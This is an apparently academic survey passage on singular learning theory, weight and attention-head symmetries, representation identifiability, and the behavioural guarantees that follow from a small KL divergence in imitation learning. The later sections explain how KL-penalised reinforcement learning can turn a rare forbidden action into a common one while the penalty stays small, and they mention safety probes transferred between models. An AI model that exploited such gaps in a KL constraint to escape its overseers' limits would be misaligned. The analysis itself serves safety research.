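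The learning coefficient takes the place of half the parameter count in two formulas. The first is for the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the record after averaging over the prior:

−ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ n × log loss at the best setting + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models, the penalty is (k/2) ln n. This is often too large for singular models. The second formula, which *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives, is for the expected divergence of the Bayesian prediction when the class contains the human policy:

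expected KL divergence ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n ln n)

After 1,000 choices, a regular model with two parameters has an expected divergence of about 0.001 nats. The uv model has an expected divergence of about 0.0005 nats if people choose 70/30 and about 0.0004 if they choose 50/50. When the class contains the human policy, λ is never above k/2, so having many equivalent settings doesn't make Bayesian predictions worse.

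Unlike the number of parameters, λ depends on what people do. For example, a test with 10 questions and 100 respondents has 119 parameters once one respondent's ability is fixed. By Suzuki and colleagues' formulas, λ is 59, close to half of 119, if respondents differ in their chances of answering each question correctly. If every chance is 50%, λ is 5. These results assume that the same respondents repeat the whole test many times independently, whereas testers usually add new respondents.

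λ can also be a fraction that matches no whole number of parameters. Watanabe calculates λ = ¾ for a small neural network with three parameters, so it has 1.5 effective parameters. Exact values are hard to find for larger models. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds λ for models with two parameters whose divergence behaves like a polynomial. For neural networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds, because general formulas are still largely unknown.

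### How far the theory applies to imitation

Maximum-likelihood training selects one parameter setting rather than averaging over many. Murfet and colleagues explain that its expected divergence is about C/n, where the constant C is generally larger than λ in singular models. C equals λ in regular models, and also in the uv model, because its policies are the same as those of an ordinary model with one logit. In small neural-network experiments by Murfet and colleagues, averaging over only the last layers' weights gave better predictions than a single setting.

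Nobody knows how much of the theory carries over to ordinary training. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), λ should be useful outside Bayesian learning, but its link with performance on new data may not hold there. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) treats it as an open question whether the theory predicts which solution gradient descent reaches.

The theory also assumes that the data are drawn independently from one distribution, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note. Watanabe further assumes that all the best parameter settings give the same policy, and adds a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio that can fail when a model is both singular and misspecified.

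If several policies tie for best, the formula for the marginal likelihood changes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) finds an additional term proportional to √n, which eventually outweighs λ ln n. This size makes sense because the tied policies' log-likelihoods on a finite record typically differ by order √n, and the Bayesian average gives more weight to whichever policy happens to fit better.

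### What the remedies change

Fixing a reference score removes a redundancy without removing any policies. If we set s_B = 0 in the 70/30 example, s_A = 0.847 is the only best value. Setting u = 1 in the uv model works too, since v can still produce any logit. In a mixture, we can require the first centre to be the smaller one, although this doesn't help if the components coincide. One constraint may not be enough. For example, Suzuki and colleagues fix one respondent's ability at zero, but doubling every a and halving every ability and difficulty still gives the same probabilities.

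A weight penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. In a log-linear model this always gives a unique optimum, but it also changes the policy. With a penalty of 0.05 × (s_A² + s_B²), the best policy in the 70/30 example is about 67/33. If we fix s_B = 0 and apply the same penalty, it is about 64/36, so the penalty's effect depends on how we parameterise the policy class. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, both versions return to 70/30, and the scores in the first approach 0.424 and −0.424, the smallest that fit. In a model that isn't log-linear, the optimum may not be unique even with a penalty. In the uv model, as a penalty on u² + v² shrinks towards zero, two equally good optima approach u = v = 0.92 and u = v = −0.92.

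Data never change the prior's relative weights for parameter settings that fit equally well. If s_A and s_B have independent standard normal priors, the data gradually determine their difference, but the distribution of their sum stays the same as in the prior. This doesn't affect predictions, which depend only on the difference.

The last remedy is to treat all settings that give the same policy as one equivalence class, and to report only quantities that are the same for every setting in the class, such as s_A − s_B. Suzuki and colleagues show that grouping the settings that differ only by rescaling makes their testing model locally regular, provided that a is nonzero for every question and respondents differ in ability.

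These remedies are harmless when the equivalent settings agree in every context. When they agree only in the contexts that occur, choosing between them also chooses how the imitator will act elsewhere. In the braking example, where every recording has two hazards, the remedies lead to these policies:

| Remedy | Brakes with two hazards | Brakes with one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Fix β = 0 | 90% | 90% |
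| Fix α = 0 | 90% | 75% |
| Vanishing penalty on α² + β² | 90% | 79% |
| Independent standard normal priors, unlimited data | 90% | 95% of the weight between 61% and 90% |
| One equivalence class for all settings that fit | 90% | Undetermined |

The narrower answers in the last column come entirely from the constraint, penalty or prior, because no driver in the record faced a single hazard.

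## How much of a neural network does its policy determine?

At best, a policy determines a network's weights up to a few kinds of change, such as reordering or rescaling hidden units, and its final-layer representations up to an invertible linear map. Both results hold only when two networks have exactly the same policy. If their policies are very close in KL divergence but not identical, their representations can be unrelated. Even networks with identical policies can change differently under the same fine-tuning.

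### Weight changes that leave the policy alone

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, applies an activation function and passes the result on through its output weights. The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes three changes that cancel out by the next layer:

- Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, only changes their order. A layer of h units has h! orderings.
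- If the activation function is tanh, we can reverse the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weights, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A layer of h units has 2ʰ combinations of signs.
- If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its output weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z).

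Swapping hidden units or flipping their signs produces separate settings of the weights. Rescaling produces a continuous family of settings, with one direction per hidden unit along which the weights can change without affecting the network's output. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses a smoother activation function that allows neither sign flips nor rescaling of single units. But its hidden units can still be swapped, and the 3,072 in each layer of its smallest version can be ordered in about 10⁹³⁸¹ ways.

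Transformers have a larger continuous freedom in their attention heads, the parts that bring in information from other tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key:

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The score depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix M, we can therefore replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K without changing the score. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4) have a score of 10. If M doubles the first entry of the query and halves the second, the query becomes (4, 0.5) and the key becomes (1.5, 8), and the score is still 10.

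The head then turns the scores into weights with a softmax and uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. An output matrix maps this average back to the width of the model. We can insert a second invertible matrix between value and output, because multiplying every value by a matrix and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then multiplying.

### How many flat directions a transformer has

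The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads, and each head has a width of 64. An invertible 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries that we can vary freely, and each head has room for two such matrices. The number of flat directions is

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

This is 4.2% of the model's attention weights and about 1% of all its parameters. Biases add a few more. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and the softmax cancels it, so GPT-2's 9,216 key biases have no effect.

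*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that with H heads, the redundant share of the weights is 1/(2H). That is half of the weights for a single head as wide as the model, and one twenty-fourth for 12 heads. Morrow suggests that multi-head attention may work well partly because more of its weights affect the predictions. This is hard to test because changing the number of heads also changes which functions the layer can compute.

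Two later design changes reduce the redundancy further. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. It splits a vector of width 64 into 32 pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. The score then contains a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so M cancels only if it commutes with every one of these rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that if all the speeds differ, M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 per head instead of 4,096. If some pairs rotated at the same speed, M could also mix those pairs, leaving more free numbers.

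In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. All the heads in a group must then use the same M, which, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains for rotations, leaves one copy of the query-key freedom per group instead of one per head. The same applies between value and output. The table gives the counts for the GPT-2 layout, with four groups of three heads in the last two rows:

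| Attention | Query-key directions | Value-output directions | Share of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 589,824 | 589,824 | 4.2% |
| With RoPE | 9,216 | 589,824 | 2.1% |
| Grouped queries | 196,608 | 196,608 | 2.1% |
| Grouped queries and RoPE | 3,072 | 196,608 | 1.1% |

RoPE doesn't affect the value-output freedom, because it never rotates the values. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses rotations between value and output to look for equivalent weights that lose less accuracy when rounded to a few bits. It leaves out the query-key rotations that RoPE allows because there are too few of them to help.

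Removing the redundancy would save only these few per cent. *Your Query Is My Key* (Sidharth SS, 2026) examines the more drastic step of using the same matrix for queries and keys. This halves the query-key weights, but the model can represent fewer policies, because the score between tokens i and j must be the same in both directions and a token's score with itself cannot be negative.

### When these are the only ambiguities

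Known symmetries give only a lower limit on the ambiguity, since others might exist. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has superfluous units, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only by swaps and sign flips. Such a network with three hidden units therefore has exactly 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings.

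A unit is superfluous if its output weights are all zero, if its input weights are all zero, or if another unit computes the same thing up to sign. These cases allow many more equivalent settings, because a unit with zero output weights can have any input weights, and two identical units can divide their output weights between them in any proportion. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such settings as smaller networks embedded in a larger one. It lists similar identifiability proofs for sigmoid and some polynomial activation functions, and describes the ReLU case as a challenging open problem with only partial results.

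A small example shows why ReLU is harder. For every z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Applying this to x, y and −x − y, which add up to zero, gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

Each side is a network with three hidden units. Neither has an unnecessary unit, because the function has three separate creases and each unit can produce only one. Yet no combination of swaps and positive rescalings turns one network into the other.

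*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that such exceptions don't occur everywhere. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is an open set of parameter settings for which swaps and positive rescalings are the only ambiguities. This set has positive volume but may be a small part of the parameter space. The theorem also shows that the maximum number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output has 661 parameters, so this maximum is 621.

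They also construct an open set of settings with the opposite property. For each of these, a continuous family of other settings computes the same function, even though no network with fewer units in some of its layers does. So removing superfluous units from a ReLU network doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights are identifiable.

For a single attention layer without position encoding, the answer is almost complete. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a 2025 theorem by Tran and others under two assumptions:

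- The query, key, value and output matrices of every head have full rank.
- No two heads in the layer have the same query-key product.

If two layers that meet these assumptions give the same output for every sequence of input vectors, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in the invertible matrices described above. The second assumption matters because two heads with the same query-key product have the same attention weights. Only the sum of their value-output products then affects the output, so we could move part of one head's contribution to the other without changing the output. Both assumptions hold for almost all values of the layer's weights.

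Adding a fixed position vector to each input, as the original transformer did, doesn't change this result, because it only shifts the inputs. For RoPE, Tran and colleagues prove that the query-key ambiguity comes entirely from the smaller set of matrices, which rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates.

Two gaps remain between these theorems and a trained language model. The theorems assume that the functions agree on every possible input vector, not just on the contexts that occur. They also mostly concern a single layer, and two deep networks with the same policy might divide the work between their layers differently. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) address the second gap in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. Under a condition they call compositional identifiability, a complete list of the symmetries of each layer gives a complete list for the whole network.

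### What equal policies imply about the final layer

Many researchers care less about the weights than about the representations, the vectors that a network computes for each context. As an earlier section explained, a language model's final layer turns context x into a vector h(x) of width d and gives token a a logit of h(x) · w(a). Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under a diversity condition, two models of the same width with the same policy have final-layer representations that are equal up to an invertible linear map. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, state the condition in two parts. For some reference token a₀,

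- the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions;
- the differences w(a) − w(a₀) span all d dimensions.

The proof is short. If the second model has vectors h′ and w′ and the same policy, then the log-odds between any token and a₀ are the same in both models:

h(x) · [w(a) − w(a₀)] = h′(x) · [w′(a) − w′(a₀)]

Choose d tokens whose differences in the first model are linearly independent, and put these differences into the columns of a matrix L. Put the second model's differences for the same tokens into L′. Then Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x), and since L is invertible,

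h(x) = A h′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every context. It is invertible because the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions, which would be impossible if A had rank less than d. The argument works on any set of contexts that meets the condition, so models that agree only on human contexts have linearly related representations on those contexts, but possibly not on others.

The second part of the condition is easy to meet when there are many more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 to 1,600. When the condition fails, some directions of h(x) may never affect the output, and the policy does not determine them. Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to this case and to models of different widths. The parts of the representations that affect the output are still related by an invertible linear map.

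A linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model's final layer, it is parallel in every model with the same policy, as long as the diversity condition holds. But a linear map can change angles and lengths. For example, the map that sends (u, v) to (u + v, v) turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The policy therefore doesn't determine the cosine similarity between two contexts or the activity of a single unit.

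This favours linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to detect properties such as whether a text is harmful. If a linear probe works on h′, another linear probe gives exactly the same scores on h. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if a family of probes has a finite number of free coefficients and keeps this property under every invertible linear map and shift, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case, which is the simplest useful one.

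Earlier layers have no comparable guarantee. Suppose a hidden unit has activations of 1, 0 and 1 in three contexts, so it represents the first and third identically. Adding a second unit with activations of 10, 10 and 0 and output weights of zero leaves the network's output unchanged. But the cosine similarity across the two units is 0.995 between the first and second contexts and only 0.10 between the first and third.

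Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied this effect in networks with one hidden layer. They found that networks computing exactly the same function can have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs, and that networks computing different functions can have highly correlated patterns. The patterns can vary more when a network has more spare units. Under some conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the same function makes the pattern unique again. In the example, this would remove the idle unit.

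### A small divergence doesn't make representations similar

Trained models never have exactly the same policy, so we need to know whether models with nearly equal policies have nearly linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they need not, however small the KL divergence between the policies is.

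Their construction rearranges the tokens' vectors, and a case with four tokens and a width of 2 shows how it works. In the first model, the vectors w for A, B, C and D have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. There are four contexts, each with a vector h of length 1 that points the same way as its favourite token. In the second model, B and C swap places, and the contexts that favour them move too:

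| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | A | B | C | D |
| Second model | A | C | B | D |

In the first model, the contexts that favour A and C have opposite vectors, which add up to zero. In the second model, the vectors for those contexts are perpendicular, so their sum is not zero. No linear map can take the first model's vectors to the second's, because a linear map sends zero to zero.

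Both models have the same favourite token in every context, with a logit of ρ. The two tokens at right angles to it have a logit of 0, and the opposite token has −ρ. The models disagree only about which of the three unlikely tokens is the least likely. Averaging the difference in log-probability gives a divergence of

ρ(1 − e⁻ᵖ) / (eᵖ + 2 + e⁻ᵖ), with p = ρ

| Length ρ of the tokens' vectors | KL divergence between the models (nats) |
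|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 |

The context vectors h are the same in every row, so the representations never become more alike. The linear identifiability theorem relies on the log-odds of all tokens, including very unlikely ones. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. At ρ = 10, in the context that favours A, the first model gives B about 22,000 times the probability that the second does, but both probabilities are below 0.00005.

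Nielsen and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. As they increased the length of the tokens' vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

In this construction each context has one dominant token, and Nielsen and colleagues derive a similar result about training loss for data in which each input has only one correct label. Human text is less predictable. Where people split 70/30 between two tokens, a small divergence tightly constrains the odds between those two. But most of the vocabulary is still very unlikely in any given context, so the same effect could still occur among those tokens.

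They also looked for it in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the final representation to two dimensions so that they could plot it. Images of each class formed a cluster. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

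This supports the claim that equal losses don't imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about small divergences, because the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1 nats, which is large for ten classes. Two dimensions also force the clusters into a ring, where each has only two neighbours. A representation with hundreds of dimensions can represent many more similarities at once.

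Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five hidden-layer widths, from 16 to 256, on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. As the width increased, the networks' policies and representations became more alike on average. Only the layers before the final representation were widened, and that representation always had two dimensions. The theorem still allows wide networks to differ, but training seems to make them differ less than narrow ones.

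For this comparison they used a distance between policies that gives likely and unlikely tokens equal weight. It measures how much the rescaled differences in log-probability vary across contexts and tokens. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2dε, where d is their width and a dissimilarity of 0 means no difference. At a width of 768, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to be informative. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' logits nearly agree, their final representations are nearly linearly related, with an error that depends on how evenly the output matrix covers the directions in representation space. A small KL divergence is not enough to give either guarantee.

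In practice, separately trained language models appear to share a lot of structure. Lee and Kondor transferred probes that monitor for safety problems from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, without any labelled examples for Mistral-7B. The theorems don't explain why this worked, because the two models have different policies.

### Fine-tuning from equivalent settings

The choice between equivalent settings has no effect on behaviour until someone changes the network or measures something that depends on the weights. Consider again the policy that chooses A over B with log-odds uv. The settings (0.92, 0.92) and (8.47, 0.1) both choose A 70% of the time. Now fine-tune each with one step of gradient descent on a new example in which a person chose B, with a learning rate of 0.01:

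| Starting setting (u, v) | Chooses A before | Chooses A after one step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.92, 0.92) | 70% | 69.7% |
| (8.47, 0.1) | 70% | 58.5% |

For small steps, the log-odds change in proportion to u² + v², which is about 42 times as large at the second setting.

Pretraining can lead to either setting. When gradient descent takes very small steps, u² − v² stays constant, so a network that starts lopsided also ends lopsided. Nguyen and Montúfar study such conserved quantities in general, including those of attention layers. They point out that a network can have more symmetries than conserved quantities, so the starting point doesn't always fix the position along every flat direction. Most optimisers for language models use momentum or rescale the gradient, which can also move the network along flat directions. Morrow observed such movement in small training runs.

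Reizinger and colleagues use fine-tuning as their third case study of what the loss doesn't determine, after impossible prompts and learning from examples in the prompt. Their main evidence is a 2023 experiment by Hong Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Ordinary training of the larger model reached the same pretraining loss but a different solution, in a flatter region of the loss. After fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy on the new task differed by 10%. The experiment shows that models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the models may already have had different policies. The uv example isolates that effect in a model with only two parameters.

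Averaging the weights of two models can also fail. The one-unit network v × tanh(wx) computes tanh(x) both when w = v = 1 and when w = v = −1, but averaging these weights gives w = v = 0, and the network then always outputs zero. Tran and colleagues therefore align the heads and matrices of separately trained transformers before averaging them. In their experiments, whether weighted averages of the aligned models kept a low loss depended strongly on the type of position encoding.

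### Gradients as explanations

Researchers often use gradients to judge which parts of a network matter, treating an attention head as important if the loss changes quickly when they change its weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this measure can differ between networks that make identical predictions. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c leaves every prediction the same, but divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim proves that, as long as none of these gradients is zero, choosing a suitable c for each head can put the heads in any order of importance.

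Kim tested the effect on trained models by rescaling their heads, checking that the predictions hadn't changed, and ranking the heads again. In 66 tests on language classification models, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after was one in three. Kim also used the rankings for pruning, which deletes the least important heads. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, the two rankings of a sentiment classifier disagreed about only four of the 22 heads to delete, but one pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, close to chance for two classes.

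That was the largest gap, and it came from heads rescaled on purpose. In the eight public models that Kim examined, balancing the paired matrices required scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. But even the mildest rescalings tested changed some rankings, and common compression tools rescale weights in the same way before pruning.

Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem, because they measure how the output changes when the input does, which depends only on the function the network computes. For weights, Kim recommends either balancing each pair of matrices before measuring, using a score in which the scales cancel, or removing each head in turn and recording how much the output changes. In every test, these methods led to the same decisions before and after rescaling.

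## What does a small divergence guarantee about behaviour?

A small sequence-level divergence guarantees that an imitator will rarely do anything people never do, if it faces the same situations they did. For language models the guarantee is weak in practice, because small errors per token add up over a document. It also covers rare situations poorly, and it can fail after developers train the imitator further with reinforcement learning.

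### Bounds on events and rewards

Let K be the sequence-level divergence, and choose any event that a sequence either contains or doesn't, such as a car leaving the road. Suppose the event has probability h when people act and b when the imitator acts in the same environment. Sorting all sequences into two groups, with the event and without it, can't increase the KL divergence between the two distributions. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives

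h ln(h/b) + (1 − h) ln[(1 − h)/(1 − b)] ≤ K

If people never do it, h is zero and only the second term remains, so −ln(1 − b) ≤ K, or

b ≤ 1 − e⁻ᴷ

This bound can't be improved. An imitator that acts exactly as people do with probability e⁻ᴷ, and otherwise does the forbidden thing, has a divergence of exactly K.

For events that people sometimes cause, Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler limit:

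|h − b| ≤ √(K/2)

The bound also applies to rewards. If every sequence has a reward between 0 and R, the imitator's expected reward is within R√(K/2) of the human average. The table shows both bounds for texts of 1,000 tokens.

| Divergence per token (nats) | K | Highest probability of something people never do | Largest change in any event's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% | No limit |
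| 0.001 | 1 | 63% | 71 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 22 percentage points |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.2 percentage points |

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token would be an excellent result, since the scaling-law fits in an earlier section implied about 0.16 to 0.23 for a model like Chinchilla. Even so, the limits in the first row barely constrain behaviour. The limits in the last row are useful, but they require a divergence 10,000 times smaller than 0.01 nats, and nobody knows the entropy of human text precisely enough to confirm such a value.

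The bounds describe the worst case, in which all of the divergence comes from a single event. In practice, most of the divergence probably comes from many harmless differences in wording. But its size doesn't show where it comes from, so a small divergence can't rule out the worst case.

The limit on how often the imitator causes an event is nearly as low when people cause it very rarely as when they never do. If people do something once in a million sequences and K is 0.001, the imitator does it at most about once in a thousand. If K is 0.000001, the limit is about three in a million.

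### Does the error grow with length?

Researchers long believed that an imitator's errors could grow with the square of the task's length, a problem Ross and Bagnell analysed in 2010. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in the contexts that people meet. Its first mistake may take it to a context that people never reached, and it may then keep making mistakes until the task ends. A task of T steps has T chances for a first mistake, and each could lead to as many as T wrong actions, so the expected number of wrong actions can be as high as about T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1%, this is up to 10 wrong actions in a task of 100 steps and up to 1,000, or every action, in a task of 1,000 steps. Foster and colleagues note that this quadratic growth can occur even in an environment with only three states.

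They also prove a much better guarantee for log loss when the model class contains the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is deterministic and no sequence can earn a total reward above R, then

loss of expected reward ≤ 4R × squared Hellinger distance

For a class of N policies and a record of n sequences, the maximum-likelihood policy therefore loses at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million policies, 10,000 sequences and δ = 1%, the loss is at most 1.5% of R, whether a sequence has ten steps or ten thousand.

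The proof directly bounds the share of sequences that contain any mistake. Suppose the demonstrator acts, and at each step we also draw the action that the imitator would have taken. Let ρ be the probability that the two disagree at least once. Until the first disagreement both have the same history, so ρ is the same whichever is in control. A sequence without a disagreement adds no loss, and one with a disagreement adds at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. With a deterministic demonstrator, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. The older analysis started from an error rate per action, and a rate of 0.1% can mean a mistake in almost 10% of 100-step sequences.

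If a task gives a reward of up to 1 at each step, R grows with the task's length, so the loss can still grow in proportion to T, though this is slower than T².

The guarantee is weaker for demonstrators who act partly at random, as people do. The error shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many sequences instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. For text, Rohatgi and colleagues show that on any quality score between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score falls below the human average by at most the Hellinger distance between the two policies. In the example with a million policies and 10,000 sequences, that distance is at most 0.061 for texts of any length.

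These results require several conditions:

- The model class contains the human policy. Otherwise the error can grow with length, as an earlier section explained.
- The class doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Transformers help here because they use the same weights at every position, whereas a class with separate parameters for each step has a ln N that grows with the number of steps.
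- The training sequences are independent, and the optimiser gets close to the highest likelihood.

The guarantees also don't require K to be small. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence, but it can be tiny when the KL divergence is large. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) gives an example using a class of policies with a single parameter. Even though the class contains the true policy, for any method that selects a policy from it, there is a case where K is at least T/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%. With n = 1,000 training sequences of T = 10,000 tokens, T/(4n) is 2.5 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to be useful.

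A few extreme sequences can dominate K. If people do something once in 10,000 times and it never comes up in a record of 1,000 choices, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, although the imitator behaves almost the same as people do. Chen and colleagues instead measure the share of human sequences that people produce at least M times as often as the imitator does. In this example the share is 0.01% for any M above about 1. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task with sequences of three lengths. At the end of training, K was proportional to sequence length, but this share didn't vary with length.

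Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training imitators with the same architecture as the demonstrator, so that the policy class contained the demonstrator's policy. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep R constant. The loss of reward stayed about the same, falling slightly with length in Beamrider. It rose slightly with length in a driving task and clearly in a task where a small transformer had to close all the open brackets in a string. The researchers attribute these increases to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex in longer tasks. The network's weights grew much more with length in the bracket task than in the driving task, which supports that explanation, but their size is only an indirect measure of complexity.

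A small divergence from the human policy is sufficient for a reward close to the human one, but not necessary. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme case where an imitator can maximise the reward without any data, though no amount of data is enough to match a particular demonstrator. The paper also shows that maximum likelihood can fail to earn a high reward when we know only that the reward belongs to a small class, and not that the demonstrator's policy does. Other methods can still succeed in that setting.

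### What a rare context can hide

A serious error in a rare context barely changes the average divergence. If a context occurs once in a million and the imitator assigns a probability of one in a billion to the action people always take there, the error adds only 0.00002 nats. A held-out set of a million contexts has a 37% chance of not containing that context.

The context might be much more common after deployment, for example if users look for prompts that produce strange answers. If no context is more than c times as frequent in use as in the human data, the average divergence in use is at most c times the average on the human data. If this context became 1,000 times as common, it would add 0.02 nats to the average instead of 0.00002. No such limit exists for contexts that never occur in the human data (see the section on uniqueness).

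Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can lack a whole ability even when its divergence is arbitrarily small. Their example is in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They use an idealised training distribution in which each document follows one of many hidden patterns. Given enough examples, a perfect imitator identifies the pattern and gives the right answer. Yet for every ε > 0 and every sufficiently long prompt, there is another model that is within ε nats of the distribution but gives a wrong answer the highest probability.

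The construction swaps the probabilities of the best and second-best answers after such a prompt and leaves everything else unchanged. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the divergence on that prompt is 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats. The probability of such a prompt approaches zero as its length grows, so the average divergence does too. For a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, the average is less than two billionths of a nat.

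This proves that a low loss doesn't imply in-context learning, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. The construction uses a different model for each prompt length, whereas if a single model failed on every prompt containing examples, all of those failures would add to its loss. Real language models do learn in context. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an explanation of this must include the architecture and training method as well as the loss.

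### Closeness doesn't carry over to a third policy

Developers often start with an imitator and use reinforcement learning to raise a reward, while penalising the new policy for moving away from the imitator. The penalty keeps KL(new ‖ imitator) small, and imitation keeps KL(human ‖ imitator) small. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the new policy still need not be close to the human one, because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

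In their example, people never take one particular action. The imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the new policy is identical to the imitator. KL(human ‖ imitator) is 0.005 nats and KL(new ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(new ‖ human) is infinite because the new policy sometimes takes that action, which has zero probability under the human policy.

A new policy that takes the action 0.5% of the time may be harmless, but reinforcement learning can make a rare action common. If the imitator does something with probability b, a policy that always does it, and otherwise follows the imitator, has a divergence of −ln b from the imitator. For example, if an imitator with K = 0.001 does something forbidden in 0.1% of texts, a policy that does it in every text is only 6.9 nats away. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.0069 nats per token, which looks like a very small change.

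The penalty would work better if it measured divergence from the human policy instead of from the imitator. Any policy with a finite divergence from the human policy gives zero probability to whatever people never do. But developers can't compute that penalty from demonstrations, as an earlier section explained.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence wouldn't help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that under such a limit, even with a perfect imitator, the reward-maximising policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. This is dangerous if the reward is flawed.

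### Reinforcement learning on a Bayesian imitator

Their main theorem shows that the problem remains even for an ideal imitator with a great deal of data. This imitator predicts using a Bayesian mixture of every computable policy that people might be following. It starts with a simplicity prior like the one in the section on uniqueness, where each extra bit of program length halves a policy's weight.

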